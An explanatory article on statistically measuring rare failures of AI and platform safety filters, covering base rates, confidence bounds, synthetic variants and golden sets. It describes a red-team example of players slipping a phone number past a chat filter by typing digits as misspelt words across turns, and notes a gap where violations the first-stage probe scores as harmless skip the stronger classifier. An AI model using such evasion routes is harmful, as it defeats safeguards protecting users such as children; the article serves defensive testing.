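# Testing AI safety filters at scale: human findings, synthetic cases and the measurement of rare failures

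## What a safety filter does and why its failures are hard to see

A safety filter is a classifier, or a set of classifiers, that automatically applies a written safety policy to what people send to an online platform or an AI system, or to what the AI system sends back. The policy sets out which content or behaviour the operator does not allow. Social networks, games with chat and AI assistants run these filters mostly because there is too much content to moderate by hand. Users of the gaming platform Roblox send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and Roblox estimated in July 2025 that moderating them manually would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock.

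At that volume, a filter can be right almost every time and still let through thousands of messages that break the rules. These failures are hard for operators to see, partly because they are rare among the harmless messages and partly because an operator's main record of rule-breaking is usually the filter's own output.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A policy usually divides into categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a filter trained on five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, such as hateful content that includes threats. Context matters even when the definitions are detailed. The paper's policy treats "I will kill you" as violence, though the same words may be unobjectionable in a novel. A violation is therefore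 an item that breaks the policy according to the best available expert judgement, whether or not the filter flags it.

The filter gives each item a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be a violation. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks or flags whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless items. According to Roblox (2026), the 2026 version of its voice chat filter catches 61% of violations at a setting where it wrongly flags 1% of permitted speech.

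Operators handle this trade-off differently. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the company set a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. Facebook could still send posts below the threshold to human reviewers or limit their distribution. Roblox, by contrast, trains its systems to err on the side of removal.

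Some filters chain several classifiers together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter for the company's Claude models in which a lightweight probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This saves computing power, but a violation that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier.

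However the filter works inside, each decision has one of four outcomes. The filter can block a violation, pass a violation (a miss), block a permitted item (a false alarm) or pass a permitted item. Four rates describe the results, and each has its own denominator:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are violations.
- The miss rate is the share of violations that the filter lets through. Many papers give recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate.
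- Residual prevalence is the share of items passed by the filter that are violations.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted items that the filter blocks.

Suppose a service handles 100 million messages a day, and 10,000 of them (0.01%) are violations. Its filter catches 99% of the violations and wrongly blocks one in every thousand permitted messages.

| | Violations | Permitted messages | All messages |
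|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 9,900 | 99,990 | 109,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 99,890,010 | 99,890,110 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter lets through 100 violations a day, so the residual prevalence is 100 divided by 99,890,110, or about one in a million. In general, with prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*,

residual prevalence = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

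When *p* and *f* are both small, this is roughly *p* × *m*, which here is 0.0001 × 0.01. Someone reading passed messages at random would have to read about a million, on average, to find one miss. Yet the same filter lets through about 36,500 violations a year.

### Three meanings of 0.01 percent

A "failure rate of 0.01 percent" may refer to prevalence, the miss rate or residual prevalence. For a service with 100 million messages a day, these three readings imply very different numbers of missed violations.

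| Quantity that equals 0.01% | Meaning | Violations missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | One message in 10,000 is a violation | Anywhere from 0 to 10,000, depending on the miss rate |
| Miss rate | One violation in 10,000 gets through | 1, if prevalence is also 0.01% |
| Residual prevalence | One passed message in 10,000 is a violation | About 10,000 |

To judge a filter by its residual prevalence, one also needs to know what share of incoming messages were violations. With a residual prevalence of 0.01%, the filter stopped about 99% of violations if they made up 1% of incoming messages, but almost none if they made up 0.01%.

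Published rates also differ in their unit, which may be items, views, messages or users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence at the image-sharing platform Pinterest as the share of all content views on a given day that were views of violating content. A violating post with a million views therefore counts as much as a million violating posts with one view each, and a post that nobody sees doesn't count at all. This makes a view-based rate the better guide to how much harm users met, but an item-based rate, which counts every post equally, is closer to the filter's workload.

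### Measured base rates

Roblox reported that users uploaded about a trillion pieces of content between 17 February and 31 December 2024, and that its systems detected violations in "as little as 0.01%" of them. That is roughly 100 million items, or about 300,000 a day. An earlier Roblox page, *Driving Civility and Safety for All Users*, gives a lower rate, 0.0063% of about 205 billion items. The two percentages alone don't show whether the rate rose because users misbehaved more, the filters improved or Roblox counted different categories.

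In an early measurement for AI systems, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. More recently, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The estimated rates are higher when counted by user, at 0.07% of people active in a given week for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These users are in distress and have not necessarily broken any rule, so the failure to look for is a bad reply from the model. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small changes in method can noticeably shift the estimates.

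In Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), violating content made up about 0.01 percent of Snapchat views in the second half of 2025, or one view in 10,000. For self-harm and suicide, the rate was 0.00015 percent, or three views in two million. But Snap's *Transparency Report Glossary* limits the measure to content that someone reported or that Snap acted on proactively, so it leaves out views of violations that nobody found.

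Meta uses a different method, described in its *Prevalence metric*. Reviewers label samples of views, and the company uses them to estimate what share of all views showed violating content. Because the samples include posts that no filter flagged, the estimate includes violations the filters missed. It is similar to residual prevalence, but it weights items by views and includes views from before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16% of Facebook views. For the rarest violations, the samples contain too few cases for an estimate, so Meta can give only an upper limit.

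Violations in a single category often make up between one in a thousand and one in a million of whatever the operator counts. The exact rates can't be compared directly, because the units differ and because Roblox and Snap count only detected violations, while Meta estimates the total, including those nobody detected.

### Why detected violations do not reveal missed ones

Two platforms with 100 million messages a day could each report detecting violations in 0.01% of them, or 10,000 messages, even if one had 10,100 violations and the other had 100,000. The first platform's filter would have missed 100 violations and the second's 90,000. A better filter can also make a platform look worse, because catching more violations raises the detected rate.

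Facebook's dispute over hate speech in 2021 was about this gap. Rosen wrote that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, its own systems had found over 97% before any user reported it. He also conceded that this proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen suggested that Facebook was missing most of it. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes one in which staff estimated that the company deleted less than 5% of all hate speech posted, and called even that optimistic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021) compared the same estimate with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. A company spokeswoman replied that the findings relied on selected documents that were mischaracterised and lacked context.

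Both sets of percentages could be true. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 5,000, of which its own systems found 4,850. The proactive rate is then 97% and the miss rate is 95%. Rosen's other statistic, that hate speech made up only 0.05% of views, is also compatible with the leaked estimate, because hateful posts can be a tiny fraction of what people see even if most of them remain online.

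*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, shows how user reports can put an upper limit on a filter's recall. A report confirms a miss when the platform had left the item up but removes it after the report, under the same policy and on the same evidence. If the platform correctly removed *T* violations and reports confirmed *C* more, recall is at most *T* / (*T* + *C*). With a million correct removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, the limit is about 87.7%. This limit holds however few people report, because unreported misses can only make true recall lower. Reports can therefore show that a filter is bad, but never that it is good. Agarwal and colleagues say that nobody can measure recall without finding violations among the items left up.

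Users can report far fewer misses than actually occur. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms are under-reported and that some users don't report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. The problem is probably worse for an AI assistant, since a person who asks for forbidden instructions and gets them has no reason to complain.

### Why accuracy is no help

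The most familiar measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. It is nearly useless for rare violations. When one message in 10,000 is a violation, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.99% accurate. The filter in the worked example stops 99 of every 100 violations but scores lower, at 99.90%, because it makes 100,090 mistakes a day, nearly all of them false alarms.

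Markov and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they checked their data labellers' work. Agreement between labellers and auditors could be "arbitrarily high" because harmless text was so plentiful. For each category, they therefore audited ten samples that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated more likely than not to be undesired. The wording of the law does not yet account for this problem. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy, although the official reporting template also includes precision and recall.

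Precision, the share of blocked items that really are violations, can be low even when accuracy is high. In the worked example it is 9%, because only 9,900 of the 109,890 blocked messages were violations. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of the blocks in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 10,000. Error rates on real platforms also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, but about one in ten of its removals was a mistake.

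### One case from discovery to retest

Suppose a red-teamer, someone who tries to make a system fail so that others can fix it, discovers that two players can get a phone number past a chat filter by taking turns to type the digits as misspelt words. The trick is realistic, since Roblox built the second version of its filter for personal information to read messages in their conversational context, partly to catch shared exchanges and phonetic spellings. A policy expert confirms that the exchange is a violation and adds it to the golden set, a small collection of expert-labelled cases used as the reference for correctness. Using it as a seed case, a language model writes several thousand synthetic variants in other languages, with other slang or split across more messages, along with harmless lookalikes such as players reading out scores. The team runs the filter on all of them and picks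 a few hundred for people to review, favouring those likely to improve the filter most. Some variants don't break the policy, and a few show that the policy is unclear, perhaps because it never specified whether half a phone number counts. The team rewrites the unclear rule, retrains the filter on some of the confirmed failures and puts others into a regression suite, the collection of past failures that every new version must handle correctly. It then tests the new version on a held-out set of cases that nobody used for training or tuning. To learn how often players actually use the trick, the team still has to sample live chat, because the number of failing variants depends mostly on how many the model was told to write.

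## How many test cases a claim about a rare failure needs

If the retrained filter handles every case in its held-out set correctly, that result puts an upper limit on its failure rate, and the limit falls as the number of cases grows. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a team needs about 30,000 independent cases with no failures. The team needs more cases if the filter fails even once, or if the cases resemble one another, as synthetic cases do.

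### The rule of three

If a filter fails on a share *p* of all cases, it handles one randomly drawn case correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly

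*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a test that finds no failures in n cases shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a bound p of 0.01%, the full formula, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), gives 29,956 cases. If the filter's true failure rate were above 0.01%, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would find no failures. A team that wants 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula and needs about 46,000 cases with no failures.

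The rule comes from medicine, where a small trial often ends without any case of a feared complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. After a hundred operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 3%.

When the filter fails *k* times in *n* cases, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning. Its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures. Each failure raises the number of cases a team needs to support the same claim.

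| Failures observed | Cases needed for an upper bound of 0.01% | Observed failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 0.0021% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 0.0032% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 0.0039% |

These bounds are one-sided because a safety claim only needs to rule out rates that are too high. Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval by default. After a clean test, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/*n*, so 30,000 clean cases would give 0.012%, slightly above the target.

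Many evaluations of language models use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval has zero width when a model gets every question right, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

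Rare failures cause the same problem in much larger tests, because the problem depends on the number of failures. With one failure in 30,000 cases, the simple method gives an interval from −0.003% to 0.0099%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end seems to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.01%. The exact one-sided upper bound is 0.016%, which is too high to support that claim.

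Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. When a test finds no failures, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely also gives a bound of almost exactly 3/*n*. The one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/*n*, which is slightly too optimistic for this purpose.

### What a small test misses

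At a true failure rate of 0.01%, a test of 1,000 cases shows no failures 90% of the time, and a test of 10,000 cases shows none 37% of the time. Public test suites are often smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight of them, including AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on 0.01% of such prompts would pass every AdvBench prompt 94.9% of the time. A test on AdvBench with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. The same result on the largest of the eight suites, which has 2,100 questions, supports an upper bound of 0.14%.

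Seven of the eight suites are still large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which takes only 299 clean cases. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. If the rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, 520 clean cases multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 0.97, which barely changes them. Cutting those odds tenfold takes 46,049 clean cases.

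Developers rarely publish the numbers needed for such a calculation. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

The gap is similar for retrained models, which include many safety filters. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None of the models' documentation gave the rate at which repeating the training would produce a model below a required standard. After five training runs, all successful, the upper bound on that failure rate is still 37% at 90% confidence. To show at the same confidence that fewer than one run in ten fails, a developer needs 22 successful runs in a row.

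Choi and colleagues also trained models with 36 different setups. After five runs, a rule that approved any setup with an observed failure rate of at most 10% approved 19 of them. The exact bound approved none, because five runs are too few to establish a failure rate that low.

Good filters also often fail small tests. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.005%, half the claimed maximum, has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 cases without a failure. A filter would need a true rate of about 0.0007% to pass 80% of the time. A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. With about 194,000 cases and up to 12 failures allowed, the filter at 0.005% passes about 82% of the time, while one at 0.01% still passes only 5% of the time. A team should therefore base the size of its test on the failure rate it expects as well as the maximum it hopes to claim.

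### Estimating a rate and comparing two versions

Showing that a failure rate lies below some limit takes fewer test cases than estimating the rate itself. An estimate's relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. To estimate a rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence, a team needs to observe about 96 failures. At a rate of 0.01%, that takes about 960,000 test cases.

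The number of model runs needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million runs.

Comparisons between two filters need a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two versions with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each tested on its own random sample, the number of cases per version is approximately

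*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% error rate, and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a fall from 0.01% to 0.005%, a team needs about 470,000 cases per version. It would expect about 47 failures from the old version and 24 from the new one. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur gives 4,670 cases per version, a hundredth as many.

With too few test cases, chance variation can look like a safety problem. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, first used ten harmful prompts to check whether training had made a model less likely to refuse. The refusal rate seemed to fall by ten percentage points. With 50 prompts, the evidence no longer supported a fall. Even the larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether safety had worsened.

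A team needs fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes much of the noise when two models tend to get the same questions wrong. For rare failures, the useful cases are those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version fixes half of the old failures and introduces no new ones, about 160,000 shared cases are enough for 80% power. The number rises back towards 470,000 if the new version introduces new failures but the overall failure rate is still half the old one.

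### Which cases belong in the count

The test cases must come from the population that the claimed rate describes. To estimate residual prevalence, the share of passed messages that are violations, reviewers can read 30,000 random messages that the filter passed. If they find no violations, they can conclude that the share is below 0.01%. But if only 0.01% of all messages were violations before filtering, a filter that blocks nothing would have about the same residual prevalence.

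Showing that the miss rate is below 0.01% requires 30,000 real violations, and the filter must have caught all of them. If one message in 10,000 is a violation, finding that many requires a random sample of about 300 million messages, which is three days of traffic for the service with 100 million messages a day. People would have to judge every message in the sample, including those the filter passed.

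Even the modest claim that the filter misses fewer than 1% of violations requires testing it on 299 violations, and finding that many takes about three million random messages. Teams can reduce the work by sampling suspicious messages more often and weighting the results to correct for this, or they can have a model write the violations.

### Why synthetic cases count for less

A generator can quickly turn 300 seed cases into 30,000 variants, but these are not 30,000 independent tests. If a filter misses a phone number that two players split between them, it will probably also miss many versions with different digits or spellings.

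Kim and colleagues saw this kind of clustering when they changed the names and numbers in several school maths problems to generate about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about coloured balls, about 82% of an open OpenAI model's failures occurred when one fraction was 2/7. Tests without that value would have made the model look far more reliable.

The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. With *m* variants per seed and a within-seed correlation of *ρ*,

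design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

A correlation of 0 means that a failure on one variant does not help predict the results for others from the same seed, and a correlation of 1 means that all variants from a seed fail or succeed together. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect, and it is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. For 300 seeds with 100 variants each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 30,000 variants give the same precision as about 1,440 independent cases. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate, which is 20 times the target.

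Generating more variants of the same seed barely helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the effective number of repeated ratings of the same item can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between those ratings. The same limit applies to variants of a seed, so at a correlation of 0.2, one seed counts as at most five independent cases, however many variants the generator writes.

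| Variants per seed | Effective cases per seed | Seeds needed for 30,000 effective cases | Total variants |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 6,240 | 624,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 6,020 | 6 million |

Ten variants per seed already capture most of the benefit. After that, the team gains far more by looking for new seeds.

The correlation of 0.2 in this example is an assumption, but correlations in real tests have been at least that large. Miller measured the effect of clustering for Anthropic models on a maths test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of a question as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 and an effective sample of about 700 rather than 2,500. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly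 tripled. Both tests measure ordinary accuracy, so the correlation for rare filter failures could be quite different.

The 0.2% bound is also only approximate. Kaur warns against using an effective sample size in the exact interval, which assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends models that represent the clusters directly. One option is the beta-binomial model, in which each seed has its own failure rate and those rates follow a smooth curve. For the same 300 seeds and correlation, it gives a bound of about 0.07%.

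But failures may not follow a smooth curve. Suppose a few seeds expose a weakness, so that the filter fails on 20% of their variants, and it never fails on variants of the other seeds. Testing a hundred variants of each seed would almost certainly reveal any that expose a weakness. A test with no failures then shows that fewer than 1% of seeds (3/300) do so, which puts the overall failure rate below 20% of 1%, or 0.2%. Without failures to study, the team can't tell which description is right or estimate the correlation. It is safer to report the larger bound and take the correlation from earlier tests in which the filter did fail.

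Clusters also arise when testers repeat a prompt or adapt their attacks. Kaur describes a test in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced at least one response that Anthropic scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. The share of responses that are this harmful is closer to what users experience, but it is unknown because Anthropic didn't publish that count. Likewise, a hundred messages from a red-teamer count as one trial if each message is based on the reply to the last.

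Even with a correct allowance for clusters, the bound applies only to the population the generator draws from. If real users split phone numbers across voice and text chat, and the generator writes only text, a clean result is no evidence about the mixed version. More generally, Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test cases to real use, a clean test sets no upper limit on the real failure rate. The 300 seeds are also the ones that people happened to find, whereas the calculation treats them as a random sample of possible seeds.

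NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval, because another draw of questions would have given a different result. A regression suite measures performance on a fixed set of past failures, while a claim about new variants concerns a wider population.

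### Looking at results before the test ends

These calculations assume that the team fixed the number of cases in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and are tempted to stop when they look good. Suppose a team stops as soon as the exact bound reaches 0.01%, whether that happens at 30,000 cases with no failure, 47,400 with one, 63,000 with two or 77,500 with three. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.01% has a 5% chance of passing at any given one of these points, but about an 11% chance of passing at one or more of the four.

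The error keeps growing with more looks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the hypothesis were true.)

One remedy is to plan in advance how many times to check the results. Choi and colleagues require developers to fix the number of runs, the acceptable failure rate and the error level before they start. A team that may check more than once must divide the error level among the checks. If it plans five checks and wants an overall error level of 5%, it can allow 1% for each, which means it needs about 46,000 cases without a failure before it can pass the filter.

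The same problem arises when a team tests one new version after another. If every version truly fails on 0.01% of cases, and each is tested on a fresh set of 30,000, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 50%.

A more flexible remedy is a method that stays valid however often a team checks the results. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each case, bets that the filter will handle it correctly, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 0.01%. If the gambler stakes a share *λ* of the money each time, a correct result multiplies the money by 1 + 0.0001*λ*, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.9999*λ*. When the true rate is 0.01% or higher, these bets can't make money on average, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check after every case and claim a rate below 0.01%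 as soon as the money reaches $20.

A gambler who stakes a smaller share of the money needs more clean cases to reach $20 but loses less with each failure. Staking everything takes about 30,000 clean cases, the same number as a fixed-size test, but a single failure loses nearly all the money. Staking half takes about 60,000 clean cases, and each failure adds about 14,000. Since nobody knows in advance how many failures will occur, the team can spread the starting dollar evenly over all stakes between zero and one. A run with no failures then needs about 45,000 cases, 50% more than a fixed-size test.

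In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) spread the bets in this way and also start them at different times. They target the probability, which falls as testing goes on, that the next case will reveal a kind of failure the testers haven't yet seen. An early run of discoveries would ruin a gambler who had bet from the beginning, so they hold some of the money back for later bets.

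The method was tried in 1,000 simulated tests using about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. In 97.3% of the tests, the upper bound stayed above the true probability throughout the first 3,000 sessions, against a target of 95%. It was also tighter than a standard bound that is valid only if the results are checked once. Li and colleagues extend the method to weighted samples and imperfect labels, but poor labels make the tests longer.

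Zhou and colleagues use similar bets for audits in which the tester chooses each case based on earlier results, as a red-teamer does. Such an audit can show that the system performs below a required standard on some group of inputs, sometimes after only 20 observations. However, a system may pass only because the tester was weak. The audit also can't estimate the average failure rate, because the tester looks for hard cases without a fixed rule for how likely each one is to be sampled.

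## Expert labels, audits and red-team findings as the starting set

Extra variants of one seed add little to a test, so a team learns more by collecting a wider range of seeds. People supply these in five main ways: policy experts write examples, auditors recheck past decisions, red-teamers attack the filter, users report what they see, and people appeal decisions that go against them. A case can join the golden set once experts have settled the right decision on it.

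### Where seed cases come from

| Source | Failures it tends to reveal | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written examples | Errors on the central and borderline cases of each rule | Slang and tricks the experts haven't met |
| Audits of past decisions | Misses and false alarms in ordinary traffic, and labelling mistakes | Very rare violations, unless auditors look where they are likely |
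| Red-team sessions | Deliberate evasion and odd weaknesses | Failures that only ordinary use brings out |
| User reports | Misses that bother someone who sees them | Violations that everyone involved wanted |
| Successful appeals | False alarms | Misses |

Expert-written examples test whether a filter follows the policy as its authors understand it. At Roblox, policy experts hand-pick the examples that best match what they want the system to detect. But the company's young users keep inventing slang and new ways around moderation, and experts can't write examples of expressions they have never seen.

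Red-teamers try inputs that the policy would not suggest. When Markov and colleagues searched for weaknesses before releasing new versions of OpenAI's filter, they found that a hash sign raised the score for hate, probably because many hateful training examples were short tweets. The filter also gave high scores to a sentence about hating black cats. These examples show that red-teaming can find false alarms as well as misses.

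User reports draw on far more people. Roblox has tens of millions of users who can report abuse, and about 15% of eligible reports now include a marked-up capture of the scene, which helps a reviewer see what the user objected to. A random audit of messages that passed the filter can catch violations nobody reports, though it finds very few for the effort.

Appeals reveal almost nothing but false alarms, because a person whose violation got through has nothing to appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. The share depends partly on who appeals, and there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans in the later period, so the rise doesn't show that the bans became less accurate. An account ban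 may reflect much more than one filter decision, but each overturned ban is a possible seed case if the team can trace it to a particular mistake.

### What to record about a finding

Another person can reuse a finding only if they can run the same input again and know what the right result is. A screenshot of a failure with the comment "this got through" is therefore of little use six months later. The record for the phone number that two players split between them might look like this.

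| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Ten chat messages in which two players take turns to type misspelt digits |
| Context | Game text chat in English, with the 20 messages before the exchange |
| Policy clause and version | Personal information, phone numbers, version 14 |
| Expected decision | Block, agreed by two experts |
| Filter's decision | Passed by version 2.3, with a top score of 0.31 against a threshold of 0.60 |
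| Severity | High, because it allows private contact with a child |
| Source | Red-team session, adapted from an earlier attempt |

Without the context, each message looks like an innocent misspelling. The score helps the team choose a repair, because a lower threshold might catch a case that scored 0.59 but could not sensibly be set low enough to catch one that scored 0.02. Recording severity helps keep a few serious failures from being overlooked among many trivial ones. Markov and colleagues found that dividing a category by severity can also greatly reduce disagreement among labellers.

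The source of a case affects how a team can use it in statistics. Teams collect red-team findings and successful appeals because the filter got them wrong, so the failure rate among them is close to 100% however good the filter is. If a team also records that one attempt grew out of another, it can treat the two as a cluster.

Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of its policy, so experts can relabel old cases when a rule changes. For the company's daily prevalence measurements, Dobi and colleagues also store the model version, prompt, label and stated reason for each sampled item, so they can investigate an odd result with a database query instead of a new study.

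### Pinterest's golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company builds and uses a golden set. It ranks the people and systems that label content by how much Pinterest trusts them. Policy experts, who write the rules and make the final decision on what they mean, are at the top. Next are subject-matter experts, who are highly trained and label the golden set, followed by experienced reviewers, who oversee the rest of the workforce. At the bottom are language models, other classifiers and large teams of ordinary reviewers, which are cheap enough to label at scale but make more mistakes.

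Expert time is scarce, so the golden set has to be small, and Pinterest tries to make it varied. An image model turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. A second model compresses the embedding into a series of codes, the first of which assigns the item to one of 256 broad clusters. Semantic coverage is the share of those clusters with at least one item in the golden set:

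semantic coverage = clusters represented / 256.

If the set includes items from 192 of the 256 clusters, its coverage is 75%. Coverage is a fairly weak test, because a cluster counts as covered once the set has one item from it. A set of 256 pictures could have full coverage and still lack most of the ways people break a rule. The clusters also reflect what pictures look like, so they may not separate a harmless caption from one that uses coded language.

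Pinterest also measures how far the mix of clusters in the golden set differs from the mix in live traffic. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. For example, if there were only two clusters, with 99% of live content in one and 1% in the other, a golden set split evenly between them would have a divergence of about 0.28. Pinterest doesn't aim for zero, because it deliberately includes extra rare content and difficult cases. The error rate on the golden set is therefore different from the error rate users encounter.

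To choose new items for the golden set, Pinterest trains a model to estimate, from an item's embedding, the probability that the item belongs to the existing set. Items with a low probability look unlike those the experts have already labelled, so they have a better chance of going to the experts next. The candidates come from sources such as user reports and the samples Pinterest takes to measure prevalence. This method finds unfamiliar content, which may be harmless and easy to classify. It also can't find a violation that isn't among the candidates.

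Pinterest keeps each release of the golden set as a fixed version, which lets it distinguish software faults from changes in content. If the same model and prompt give different results on the same version, the software is probably at fault. If results on that version are stable but results on newly added items are worse, the content has probably changed.

### Agreement and correctness

Pinterest tests how well its labellers agree with one another (reliability) and with the golden set (correctness). Labellers who all misread a rule in the same way are reliable but wrong, and need retraining on that rule. If labellers keep disagreeing with one another, the rule itself may be unclear.

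The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two reviewers agree. Like accuracy, it is high when violations are rare, even if the reviewers hardly ever flag the same ones. For example, if two reviewers read the same 10,000 messages and each flags ten, with no overlap, they still agree on 99.8% of the messages.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
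| First reviewer flags | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First reviewer passes | 8 | 9,982 | 9,990 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

They agree on 9,984 messages, or 99.84%, but on only two of the 18 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, which Pinterest uses, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer had flagged the same number of messages at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.001² + 0.999², or about 0.9980, so kappa is (0.9984 − 0.9980) / (1 − 0.9980), or about 0.20.

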